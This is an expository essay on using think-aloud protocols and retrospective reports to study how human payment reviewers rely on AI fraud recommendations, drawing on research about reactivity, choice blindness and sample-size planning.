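The evaluator first needs a place where thinking aloud won't affect anyone else. Ericsson and Simon note in their 1998 article that a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient, so researchers give doctors written cases instead. Payment reviewers don't meet customers, so they can work at their normal screen in a quiet room, on past payments they haven't seen.

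Reviewers also need to know who will hear the recording. Van Someren and colleagues warn that experts may avoid steps they are unsure of if a manager could learn of their failures. The evaluator should promise that managers won't hear the recordings, if that is true. If managers will hear them, the sessions are better evidence of how reviewers work in front of a manager than of how they normally work.

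The evaluator writes the instruction beforehand and reads it out. At the payment company, the evaluator could say, "Review these payments as you normally would. While you do, say everything that goes through your mind." Van Someren and colleagues advise against "Tell me what you think", because people may take it as a request for opinions, or feel that only careful reasoning is worth saying. They also keep the instruction short, since the more the experimenter says, the more people speculate about what she wants. For the same reason, the instruction should not mention the AI.

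The evaluator then gives the reviewer a warm-up task. Ericsson and Simon suggest mental multiplication, such as 24 × 36, which should produce fragments like "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". If the reviewer instead explains what she is doing, as in "I'm starting with the units because that's how I learned it", the evaluator should correct her during practice, since a correction later would interrupt the review. Van Someren and colleagues find that most people talk fluently after a few minutes to a quarter of an hour, and they advise stopping with anyone who still can't. The evaluator should record how many reviewers this excludes, because those who remain may not be typical.

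Once the real task begins, the evaluator speaks only if the reviewer falls silent, and then says only "Keep on talking". She should decide in advance how long a silence must last before she prompts, or she may prompt more often on the payments that interest her. Asking "What about the history?" would direct the reviewer's attention to the history. Van Someren and colleagues acknowledge that staying quiet is hard for an experimenter who knows the field and can see a mistake coming.

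Usability practitioners, who watch people use products to find design faults, often work differently. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* surveyed 197 of them in 2018, of whom 169 used think-aloud. Of those 169, 61% almost never held a practice session and 78% prompted participants with questions. Only 7% asked only for the thoughts that came naturally, while 80% also asked for feelings and 33% for design recommendations. This approach produces the explanations that Ericsson and Simon wanted to keep out, though it makes sense for improving a product, since a suggestion can be useful even if it had nothing to do with what the person did. If the payment company's usability team runs the sessions, the evaluator should give it a script and ask it not to improvise.

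### From recording to codes

Someone then has to transcribe the recording word for word, including hesitations and false starts. Van Someren and colleagues estimate that typing takes about ten times as long as the session. Speech-recognition software can now do much of this work, but someone should check that it hasn't removed the pauses or tidied the grammar. Van Someren and colleagues recommend leaving out question marks, because a typist often can't tell whether a phrase was a question. They also advise against noting tones of voice, because listeners disagree about them. Clicks from the screen log go in a separate column.

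The next step is to divide the transcript into segments, which are short units of speech that usually end at a pause. People who do this while listening to the recording generally agree on where the breaks fall, but agree less when they have only the text.

Before anyone codes the segments, the evaluator needs a task analysis, which is a list of the ways a reviewer could reach a decision. A reviewer deciding on a payment could copy the system's recommendation, check the system's reasons, or form her own view before looking at the recommendation. The evaluator writes down what each of these would sound like. A reviewer who copies might say "says approve, okay", while one who forms her own view would mention the payment's details and give a verdict before mentioning the recommendation. These predictions become a coding scheme, which the evaluator tests on a few pilot transcripts and revises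 before using it on the rest.

The coders should not know what the reviewer decided or whether the payment turned out to be fraudulent. They also should not know what the AI recommended, unless they need that to code the remarks. Someone who knows that a reviewer approved a fraudulent payment will probably read an ambiguous "fine" as careless. Van Someren and colleagues suggest shuffling the segments so that coders see as little context as possible. Shuffling also helps when the evaluator wants to study the order of the reviewer's thoughts, because if coders use a remark's position to decide what it means, the sequence of codes is not independent evidence of that order.

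At least two people should code the same sample, so that the evaluator can measure how well they agree. The simple percentage can mislead when one code is rare. Suppose that two coders each mark 10 out of 100 segments as mentions of the recommendation, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 segments, which sounds good. But if they had each marked 10 segments at random, they would have agreed on about 82: both would mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and neither would mark 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Van Someren and colleagues recommend a measure called kappa, which corrects for this:

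kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is fairer than the raw agreement of 0.90, because the coders agreed on only five of the 15 segments that either had marked. The evaluator should rewrite the definition of a mention before using these codes.

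### One payment, segment by segment

Suppose a reviewer is thinking aloud about a transfer of £4,800 to a building firm. The system recommends "approve" and gives the reason "Customer has paid this firm before". Coders received the segments in shuffled order with a copy of the payment screen, which they needed to recognise the system's words. They did not see the log, which the evaluator added afterwards.

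| Segment | What the reviewer says | Screen log | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "four thousand eight hundred" | 0:00, payment opens | Payment details |
| 2 | "er builder" | | Payment details |
| 3 | "says approve" | | Recommendation |
| 4 | "paid them before" | | System's reason |
| 5 | "new account number though" | | Doubt |
| 6 | "let's see the history" | 0:12, opens account history | Plan |
| 7 | (silent for seven seconds) | Scrolls through history | Silence |
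| 8 | "March … June … fine" | | Account history |
| 9 | "yeah okay" | 0:26, presses approve | Evaluation |
| 10 | "I always check the history if the number's new" | | Explanation |

Segments 3 and 4 are good evidence that the reviewer attended to the advice before she opened the history and before she decided, because she gave both the system's verdict and its reason without being asked about either. Ericsson and Simon make a similar point about people solving problems. Someone who answers "yes" when asked whether she used subgoals might be guessing that this is what people do. If she names a specific subgoal that fits the rest of the evidence, she is more likely to be remembering it.

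In segment 5, the reviewer notices that the customer has paid the firm before, but not at this account. The system's reason doesn't cover the new account, and fraudsters sometimes pose as a known supplier with new bank details. The log shows that she then carried out the plan she voiced in segment 6, so she did not simply copy the recommendation on this payment. Because she gave no verdict before reading the advice, the sequence fits a reviewer who was checking the system's reasons better than one who formed her own view first.

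The silence in segment 7 is harder to interpret. She may have been comparing account numbers, or only counting earlier payments. Ericsson and Simon found that people tend to stop talking when a task is very demanding, so gaps in a transcript may coincide with the most difficult thinking. Segment 8 shows that she considered two earlier payments and was satisfied with them. Both had gone to the old account number, so they didn't resolve her doubt about the new one, and nothing in the transcript indicates that she noticed this.

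The transcript shows that the reviewer read the recommendation and later approved the payment. The evaluator cannot conclude from this that the recommendation led her to accept weak evidence. It may have done, but she might have accepted the same evidence if the screen had shown no recommendation.

The evaluator should not count segment 10 as evidence about this payment. It is a complete sentence addressed to a listener, it came after the decision, and it describes a habit. It is still useful, because the evaluator can check the company's logs to see how often she opens the history when an account number is new.

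The transcript does not mention the destination country, but the reviewer may still have considered it, since she may have recognised a domestic payment at a glance. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol, or record of someone's spoken thoughts, "is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Similarly, if the reviewer mentions the recommendation on 12 payments out of 20, the evaluator knows that she attended to it at least 12 times, but can't conclude that the other eight decisions were independent of it.

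### What the words add to other records

A think-aloud can still correct conclusions that researchers have drawn from answers alone. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Tell Us What You Really Think* with ten trick questions. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The answer is second, though "first" is tempting. Researchers usually assume that people who answer such questions correctly have stopped to reflect, and that people who give the tempting answer have not.

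Byrd and colleagues recorded 47 people thinking aloud in person and 102 online. Raters noted whether each person reconsidered a first answer and whether they voiced a reason for or against any answer. Among correct responses, 19.8% in person and 31.5% online showed no such reflection. Among tempting wrong answers, 28.5% in person and 24.2% online did show it, as when someone wondered whether "first" was a trick answer and then chose it anyway. An evaluator could make similar errors by treating every correct override as careful and every mistaken approval as careless.

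The evidence that people reflected before giving wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that people gave right answers without reflecting. Those who reflected before a wrong answer voiced their second thoughts. Someone who answered correctly may simply have said "second", and the raters had to treat the lack of further talk as a lack of further thought. That inference calls for caution because, under the model, a quick doubt may go unspoken. Some people also mentioned that they already knew the questions, in about 27% of the recordings in the first study. The coding was uncertain too. In the first study, the raters worked before they knew the final answers, but their agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for voicing reasons. In the second study, the principal investigator did all the rating.

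Eye tracking fills some of the gaps, because it records where people look whether they mention it or not. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, compared the two methods in studies of people reading a second language. Of the 47 reading strategies on a published list, they judged that eye tracking alone could reliably identify only 13, such as rereading a passage or skipping a question. It could not identify strategies that depended on what the reader was thinking, such as using background knowledge. The comparison favours verbal reports somewhat, because an earlier researcher had compiled the list from such reports.

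Yang and colleagues then asked students to fill gaps in a text from a bank of words. They describe how two students completed the phrase "traditional festivals". The eye tracker recorded 38 pauses in one student's gaze. She read the words before the gap, looked down the list, returned to "festivals" and went straight to "traditional". The researchers thought she had first looked for a noun and then realised she needed an adjective. But only her account afterwards revealed that she had relied largely on the meaning of the neighbouring words. The other student thought aloud. He said that the gap needed an adjective and that Thanksgiving was a traditional festival, but he did not describe his rapid search through the list.

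These two examples come from a small study whose students differed greatly in ability, so the examples can't show how much each method misses on average. But they suggest that, at the payment company, clicks or eye movements can establish whether the reviewer looked at the account history, while her words may show what she made of it. If the recommendation is always on the screen, a click log can't show whether she read it, so the evaluator needs an eye tracker or a spoken mention of it.

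### What think-aloud has shown about AI advice

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied why people override an AI's prediction. They asked 26 participants to think aloud while working on two prediction tasks, one with tables of data and one with text. The AI explained its predictions by showing either how much each feature of the case had contributed or two similar past cases, along with its predictions for them and the correct answers.

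Chen and colleagues identified three routes to an override. Some people already had a strong view of the answer, and the AI disagreed with it. Others thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong features. Others suspected that the AI was bad at that kind of case. A decision log would record all three the same way, but they call for different responses. A company could help reviewers who suspect the AI is bad at certain cases by telling them which kinds of payment it handles badly, but reviewers who already had a strong view may not have considered the AI's reasons at all.

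The transcripts also helped to explain the results. People who saw the feature scores did no better than they had without the AI, and relied too much on its wrong predictions. With the similar cases, they relied less on wrong predictions, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the similar cases disrupting people's own thinking less and showing when a prediction was unreliable. This is a plausible interpretation of what people said, but the study did not test separately whether each of these effects led people to override the AI. The participants were also unusual in that 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. The AI in the study made predictions about set cases, unlike later assistants that discuss their answers with the user.

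*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) combined think-aloud with an experiment. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT (the June 2024 GPT-4o model) to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could ask ChatGPT unlimited follow-up questions and open the sources it gave, but could not search the web themselves. From what participants said and did, the researchers concluded that three things shaped how they relied on ChatGPT: the explanation that came with an answer, any contradictions within it, and links to sources.

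The researchers then tested these conclusions in an experiment with 308 people. They showed participants prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta and varied whether each answer was correct, had an explanation, and included sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

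Think-aloud was useful here for deciding what to test. A participant can say that she noticed a contradiction or wanted a source, but she can't observe how much more she trusts wrong answers in general when they come with explanations. To learn that, researchers had to compare many decisions made with and without explanations. The experiment supports the think-aloud findings about what matters on average, but it doesn't show that any one participant correctly identified what had changed her mind. The payment company could first record a few sessions to find out which parts of the screen reviewers attend to, then vary those parts in a larger trial.

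Participants in both think-aloud studies talked while they made decisions, which may have affected how they used the AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up might have made people engage more than they otherwise would.

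## Checking whether thinking aloud changes the oversight

A think-aloud recording can't show whether the reviewer would have handled the same payments differently in silence. Ericsson and Simon predicted in 1980 that plain think-aloud would at most slow people down, but at the time only a handful of experiments had found it otherwise harmless.

### The average over 94 studies

In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. For plain think-aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If half of a silent group solved a problem, a correlation of that size would mean about 47% of the speakers did. The result held when the researchers allowed for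 other factors, such as whether the task was mainly visual.

People who were asked to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than the silent groups, so an evaluator who asks "Why?" during a session is likely to see better work than the reviewer usually does. All the procedures, including plain think-aloud, tended to make tasks take longer. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, a summary of ten of the usability research firm's own studies, put the extra time at about 20%. If the company sets a quota for the session, reviewers may skip checks to make up the time, so the evaluator should let them work at their own pace.

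An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In most of MeasuringU's studies, thinking aloud barely changed how many people completed their tasks. But in one study the completion rate was 24% higher for participants who stayed silent, and in another it was 23% higher for those who thought aloud. Either difference could be due to chance, but even if both were real, the average would be close to zero.

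### Tasks on which talking made a difference

Fox and Charness (2010) report the clearest exception in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*. They used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out which piece completes a pattern. Older adults who thought aloud scored 11 IQ points higher on average than those who worked silently, but younger adults gained nothing. Nobody had asked the speakers for explanations, as Double and Birney (2019) point out in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks: learning pairs of items, comparing cubes and multiplying in one's head.

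The researchers suspected that talking helped older people to ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this. *Contributions of K. Anders Ericsson to Experimental Cognitive Psychology* (Charness, 2021) reports that Charness's laboratory found the gain from talking again in a second sample. He still considers the extent of reactivity an open question, especially when it comes to differences between people. Without an explanation for the gain, the payment company can't tell in advance which of its reviewers would work differently while talking.

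Talking can also make performance worse. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) found this with insight problems, in which the obvious approach fails and the answer comes suddenly when a person sees the problem differently. In one well-known example, a father dies in a car crash, and the doctor about to treat his injured son says, "This child is my son!" The solution is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

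In their last experiment, Schooler and colleagues gave 80 students three insight problems and three ordinary logic problems of similar difficulty. Some students worked silently. The researchers told the others to say whatever crossed their minds, without planning it, and prompted them after 15 seconds of silence. On insight problems, the students who spoke had a success rate 35 percentage points lower than the silent students. On ordinary problems, the two groups differed by less than 2 points. An earlier experiment with 40 students showed the same pattern.

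One possible reason was embarrassment, because people who have described an approach aloud must admit that it failed before they can abandon it. Schooler and colleagues tested this by telling some students to try a new approach whenever they felt stuck. The speakers still did worse on insight problems, by 22 points, and now did worse on ordinary problems too. The researchers concluded that talking draws attention to steps people can put into words and away from a search through memory they can't report.

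In later experiments, some teams found that thinking aloud disrupted insight and others found that it did not, according to *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025). The studies differed in the number of problems, the time allowed and the method of analysis, so Macchi and colleagues could not identify the cause of the conflict. In their own experiment, they gave each of 120 students a single problem. The insight problem was to move one line in a drawing of a deer so that the deer faced another way, and 57% of the silent students solved it, compared with 13% of those who spoke. The other problem was to replace letters with numbers in a sum, and 80% of the students who spoke solved it, compared with 30% of the silent students.

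These differences are large, but they come from just two puzzles, with 30 students in each group. The speakers also had to explain their procedure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simply thinking aloud. Ericsson (2002) had raised a similar objection to earlier research on the harm done by talking, arguing that it demanded particular kinds of report instead of letting people voice their thoughts freely. The objection doesn't apply to the last two experiments by Schooler and colleagues, because the instructions didn't ask for explanations.

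Some apparent failures to replicate may not be failures. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving* (Kiyokawa and Dienes, 2020) reanalysed earlier data using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and found that some studies had wrongly concluded that talking did no harm.

Catching an unfamiliar fraud may resemble an insight problem, although most payment reviews are not insight problems. The system's reason, "Customer has paid this firm before", gives the reviewer an obvious way to see the payment, and she has to abandon it to suspect that somebody is impersonating the firm. If thinking aloud keeps her from abandoning it, she might follow wrong advice more often. But being recorded might also make her more diligent, so the evaluator has to look for a change in either direction.

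### Ratings and response scales

Like talking, asking overseers which way they are leaning and how sure they are could change their decisions, although it seemed the safest question. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which students who rated their confidence after each item of Raven's matrices did better than students who did not. In a second experiment, with older adults, the ratings improved performance among people who were confident in their reasoning but worsened it among those who were not, even after the researchers allowed for ability.

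The wording may be partly responsible. In a later experiment, replacing "confident" with "likely" weakened the effect, perhaps because "confident" reminds people of their beliefs about themselves. Other studies found no effect from confidence ratings, for example on general knowledge questions. Still, "How likely is this payment to be fraudulent?" is probably a safer question than "How confident are you?", because it directs the reviewer's attention to the payment.

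In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) studied whether the layout of a rating scale can alter the bias it is meant to measure. People who already favour one option tend to read new evidence as supporting it, either by seeing the evidence as more favourable to that option or as less favourable to its rival. Researchers had usually measured both effects together, on a single scale running from one option to the other, until some introduced a separate scale for each option.

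Fifty family doctors in the UK thought aloud by telephone while they considered two patients. One patient was short of breath, from either heart failure or chronic lung disease. The other was tired, from either diabetes or depression. The first three facts about each patient pointed to one diagnosis, and the later facts supported both diagnoses equally. Half of the doctors rated each later fact on a single scale, and the other half used two scales.

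Both groups were equally likely to talk up the diagnosis they favoured, but they differed in how often they talked down the other one, so the scales seem to have changed part of the bias itself. If the payment company asks reviewers to rate separately how strongly a piece of evidence supports approving and how strongly it supports blocking, the second rating may make them consider an option they would otherwise have ignored. The study can't show whether thinking aloud affected the doctors, because all 50 thought aloud.

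### Why unchanged accuracy is not enough

Thinking aloud could change how reviewers use the AI even if it left each reviewer's accuracy unchanged. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 10 of 100 payments and right advice on the other 90.

| | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice (out of 10) | 4 | 3 |
| Rejects right advice (out of 90) | 5 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 91 | 91 |

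The reviewer is right 91 times whether she works silently or thinks aloud. But she follows 40% of the wrong advice when silent and 30% when thinking aloud. A study that measured only accuracy would find no reactivity, even though thinking aloud had made her look better at catching the system's errors. The evaluator needs to compare how often reviewers follow wrong advice in each condition, and count separately how often they reject right advice.

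Asking reviewers to justify each decision could lower the first figure by making them more careful. Schooler and colleagues cite an experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which people predicted others' personalities. Those who believed they were publicly accountable for their predictions reasoned in more complex ways and predicted more accurately. But justification doesn't always help, as the sports fans who analysed their reasons showed. In a similar study that Schooler and colleagues describe, people who wrote down why they liked or disliked strawberry jams before rating them agreed with expert tasters much less than people who only rated them.

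If the company's normal screen requires a typed reason, the evaluator should keep that requirement in the test, because it is part of the oversight she is measuring. If reviewers have to give reasons only in the test, she is measuring a stricter process than the one the company uses. The company could adopt that process permanently, but it shouldn't claim the benefit until it does.

People may also use AI advice differently because somebody will look at how they used it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested this with 220 people in the United States. Each person sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After giving a first answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew to be right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct.

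All participants knew that the study would end with a one- or two-minute video call in which a researcher would tell them whether they had won the bonus. Half also learned beforehand that the researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average participant. The instructions didn't suggest that switching was good or bad. Nobody had to think aloud or justify an answer, and the review didn't affect pay.

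People in the control group switched 79% of the time when the AI disagreed with their first answer. Those expecting a review switched 6.9 percentage points less often. Their final answers were also less accurate, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%, although an evaluator might take the reduced switching for more independent judgement. Almog calculates that they replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time.

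They don't seem to have been more careful either, since their first answers were no more accurate than the control group's and they took no longer to consider the advice. But 42 of the 110 people expecting a review said that the call made them uneasy, compared with 27 of the 110 in the control group. The most likely explanation is that they didn't want to look dependent on the AI.

The 6.9 points cover all advice that differed from people's first answers, right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much less often they followed wrong advice. The effect also seems to have varied by ethnicity. In an exploratory analysis, participants from ethnic minorities responded strongly to the prospect of a review, while white participants hardly responded. Payment reviewers might react more than these participants, because they know their managers and have jobs to keep. But if their company encourages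 them to use the system, they might follow its advice more when they know someone is watching.

### Adding a silent group

Neither these experiments nor the think-aloud studies by Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues compared people's reliance on an AI with and without thinking aloud. The payment company can make the comparison itself by having some reviewers work through the same test payments in silence.

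The evaluator should choose at random which reviewers think aloud and which work silently. If reviewers could choose, the more confident ones might volunteer to talk, and she could mistake their confidence for an effect of talking. She should also run the warm-up with everyone before assigning the groups. If she dropped people who can't think aloud fluently from only the talking group, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

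Both groups should see the same payments and recommendations, including wrong recommendations on payments the company already knows to be fraudulent or legitimate. Using past payments means no customer loses money if a reviewer approves a fraud. The evaluator then compares how often each group follows wrong advice and rejects right advice, how long the reviewers take, and how often they open the account history. If reviewers open it on every payment when talking but on only a third in silence, they are working differently even if their decisions stay the same.

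If the silent group also sits in a quiet room with an evaluator and a recorder, any difference between the groups comes from talking. But both groups might be avoiding the AI's advice because somebody is watching, as in Almog's experiment, and the comparison would not show this. To measure the effect of the whole session, the evaluator needs a third group that gets the same test payments in its normal queue. The company should tell staff that it sometimes adds test payments, without saying when.

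### How many decisions the comparison needs

Suppose that silent reviewers follow wrong advice 40% of the time, and the evaluator wants to know whether thinking aloud lowers this to 30%. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. She also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of decisions she needs in each group is approximately:

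n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much the two percentages would vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a smaller effect takes far more data. To detect a fall from 40% to 35%, she would need about 1,470 decisions per group.

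Only decisions on wrong advice count towards the 353. If the system gives wrong advice on one payment in ten, each group has to review about 3,530 payments. The evaluator can reduce this number by adding more wrong recommendations, but if she adds too many, reviewers will notice and stop trusting the system.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, as they would be if 353 different people made one each. Twenty decisions by one reviewer tell the evaluator less than one decision by each of twenty reviewers, because someone who follows wrong advice once is likely to do it again. The usual correction multiplies the number of decisions by:

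1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one person's decisions are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than decisions by different people) to 1 (identical).

Almog's results show roughly how much this matters. Participants made 6,098 decisions on advice that differed from their first answer, or about 28 each. If these decisions had been independent, the standard error of the 6.9-point effect would have been about 1.1 points. Almog allowed for repeated decisions by the same people and got 2.6 points. The 6,098 decisions therefore contained about as much information as 1,100 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.17.

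If payment reviewers are similar and each makes 20 decisions on wrong advice, the correction is 1 + 19 × 0.17, or 4.23. Each group then needs about 1,490 such decisions, or 75 reviewers. Even if each reviewer checked an unlimited number of payments, the evaluator would still need about 60 reviewers per group.

Few companies could spare so many people. A design that needs fewer has each reviewer work one session silently and one aloud, in random order and on different payments. Comparing each reviewer with herself removes lasting differences between reviewers from the comparison. With 20 decisions on wrong advice in each session, about 15 reviewers would be enough if talking affected them all equally, but more would be needed if it didn't. However, the first session may affect the second. Almog avoided this design partly because people who experience both conditions may guess what the researcher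 is looking for and act accordingly.

A small study can miss even a large effect. Suppose thinking aloud halves the rate at which reviewers follow wrong advice, from 40% to 20%, and the evaluator has 30 independent decisions in each group. She has only about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If she observes exactly the true rates, 12 out of 30 and 6 out of 30, the difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with her data, runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 43. If she reported that thinking aloud "had no effect", management would not learn that it might have prevented most of the errors.

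*The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving* (Nkenguruke, 2026), a student thesis, compared silence, thinking aloud and explaining among 28 people. It found no significant change in how many problems they solved, but talking significantly slowed them down on spatial problems. With so few people, the thesis can't rule out a change in the number of problems solved that would matter to an evaluator.

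Before the study starts, the evaluator should decide how large a change in the rate of following wrong advice she could ignore. Afterwards, she should report the confidence interval for the change next to that limit. If she could ignore 5 points and the interval runs from a fall of 3 to a rise of 2, she can treat the rate in the think-aloud sessions as a fair estimate of the rate in the silent ones. If the interval extends beyond 5 points in either direction, she should take her reliance figures from the silent group and use the recordings only to learn what reviewers notice and consider. A company with too few reviewers for any of these designs can have them all work silently and ask for their accounts afterwards.

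## Asking overseers afterwards

Overseers can't always think aloud while they work. A reviewer who phones customers to confirm their payments can't voice her suspicions while they listen, and one who clears a simple payment in four seconds has no time to say much about it. If the evaluator is investigating a fraud from last month, it is too late to record anyone's thoughts as they worked. In such cases, the evaluator has to rely on retrospective reports.

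Reviewers forget some of their thoughts within seconds of making a decision, and over the following hours they begin to confuse similar cases. A reviewer who handled 40 payments yesterday and is asked about one builder's payment may instead describe her decision about a different builder, or how she usually handles payments to builders.

Knowing how a case turned out also affects how a reviewer remembers it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Once she learns that a payment was fraudulent, the new bank account number looks like an obvious warning, and she may sincerely remember having been uneasy about it. The evaluator can avoid this by asking before anyone knows the outcome. For a past incident, the evaluator can mix the fraudulent payment with several ordinary ones from the same day and use an interviewer who doesn't know which is which. If the reviewer already knows the outcome,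 the evaluator can't undo that but should record it beside her account.

### What people forget and what they fill in

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared reports given during a task with reports given straight after it. Its 24 students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, rearranged letters such as GORRI into a word, solved Raven's matrices, and chose the better of two gambles. One pair of gambles was a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, worth $2.21 and $2.32 on average.

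Each student did 45 test problems of each kind, with a different condition for each kind. In one condition they worked silently and reported nothing, and in another they thought aloud. In the other two they worked silently and then described their thoughts after each problem, with a cue on the screen to help them. In one of these, the cue was the problem with a replay of their own eye movements. In the other, half the students saw only their own answer and half saw only the original problem.

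Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14, with no significant change on anagrams or Raven's matrices. It lengthened the work by 44% on anagrams, 22% on gambles and 7% on the rest. Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for trouble with addition, where people have to hold partial sums in mind, but under the theory talking should not have affected accuracy on the gambles. Raven's matrices looked riskier because people have to turn pictures into words, yet talking did no detectable harm to accuracy there. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers could not use theory to predict when thinking aloud was harmless, and should check by comparison with a silent group.

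On some tasks, students who worked silently but knew they would have to report afterwards also differed in accuracy from those who reported nothing. The difference was mostly in the same direction as for students who thought aloud. They may have tried harder, learned from going over each solution, or memorised a few steps so they would have something to say. The payment company should therefore ask about only a few payments, without announcing beforehand which ones.

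To study forgetting and fabrication, the researchers counted the statements in each report.

| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, seeing only the answer | Afterwards, seeing the problem | Afterwards, seeing the problem and a gaze replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Anagrams | 13 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Gambles | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Raven's matrices | 18 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

(Average statements per report, rounded.)

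Students who saw only their answer had little to help them rebuild their reasoning, so the second column of figures is the best measure of forgetting. They made 25% fewer statements about addition than students thinking aloud, and 74% fewer about Raven's matrices, even though they had finished the problem moments before. On addition and gambles, most of the loss was in the early steps. Reports on addition lost 82% of the initial inferences but only 30% of the final ones, and reports on gambles lost about half of the initial inferences and none of the final ones. If payment reviews work the same way, a reviewer will remember her verdict better than the point at which she read the recommendation.

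Students who saw the problem again reported more, but some of their statements may have been new rather than remembered. Anyone looking at three numbers can work out how to add them without remembering how she did it before. On addition, students who saw the problem again reported about a third more steps than students who had thought aloud. (The article's text describes this as a decrease, but its table shows an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspected that students were reconstructing their steps, and advised against using the original problem as a cue, especially for tasks that follow a set procedure.

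The extra steps may be real, because students who added aloud were under strain and may have left out steps they took. The researchers had no perfect record of anyone's thinking to check against. The groups were also tiny, with about three students behind each figure in the two middle columns. Still, the experiment reveals a difficulty for the evaluator. If she shows the reviewer nothing, she will get an account full of gaps, but if she reopens the payment, the reviewer can fill those gaps by reasoning from what is on the screen.

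### Reasons for choices that people never made

Russo and colleagues could only suspect that particular statements were invented. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, designed an experiment in which they could be certain that some were. An experimenter showed a participant two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Each photograph had a copy of the other hidden behind it. When the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the cards face down and, on some trials, slid the hidden card across while his sleeve covered the real choice. On those trials, the participant picked up the face she had rejected and explained why she had chosen it.

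The researchers tested 120 people on 15 pairs of faces each, with three swaps per person, and excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick. Participants noticed only 46 of the remaining 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and less similar faces noticed at most 27%. When the researchers also counted everyone who later claimed to have noticed, the total across the experiment was at most 26%. They call the effect choice blindness.

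Anyone who interviews overseers can learn from how they reached that total. Their final interview began with open questions and became steadily more specific. If they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one more swap as noticed. They found the others by describing the trick and letting people pick out the photographs they suspected. Some people also picked photographs that hadn't been swapped. The more specific questions therefore revealed more awareness of the swaps, but also brought out some false memories.

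People explained the swapped choices about as well as their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations were clearly invented, because they mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the original choice. For example, one man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Most explanations were too vague to link to either face.

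The follow-up *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) looked for subtler signs by comparing 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones. It used more than 30 measures, including hedges, pauses, laughter and vocabulary. People who had to keep talking for a minute used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about their real choices. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for so many comparisons, and neither appeared in the explanations from 2005. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

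The explanations of swapped choices showed no more signs of lying that the researchers could measure than the explanations of unswapped ones. This is weak evidence of honesty, because software that looks for such signs tells lies from truth only about 60 to 65% of the time. What people said at the end of the 2005 experiment is better evidence. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted a swap, and many were astonished to learn of the trick.

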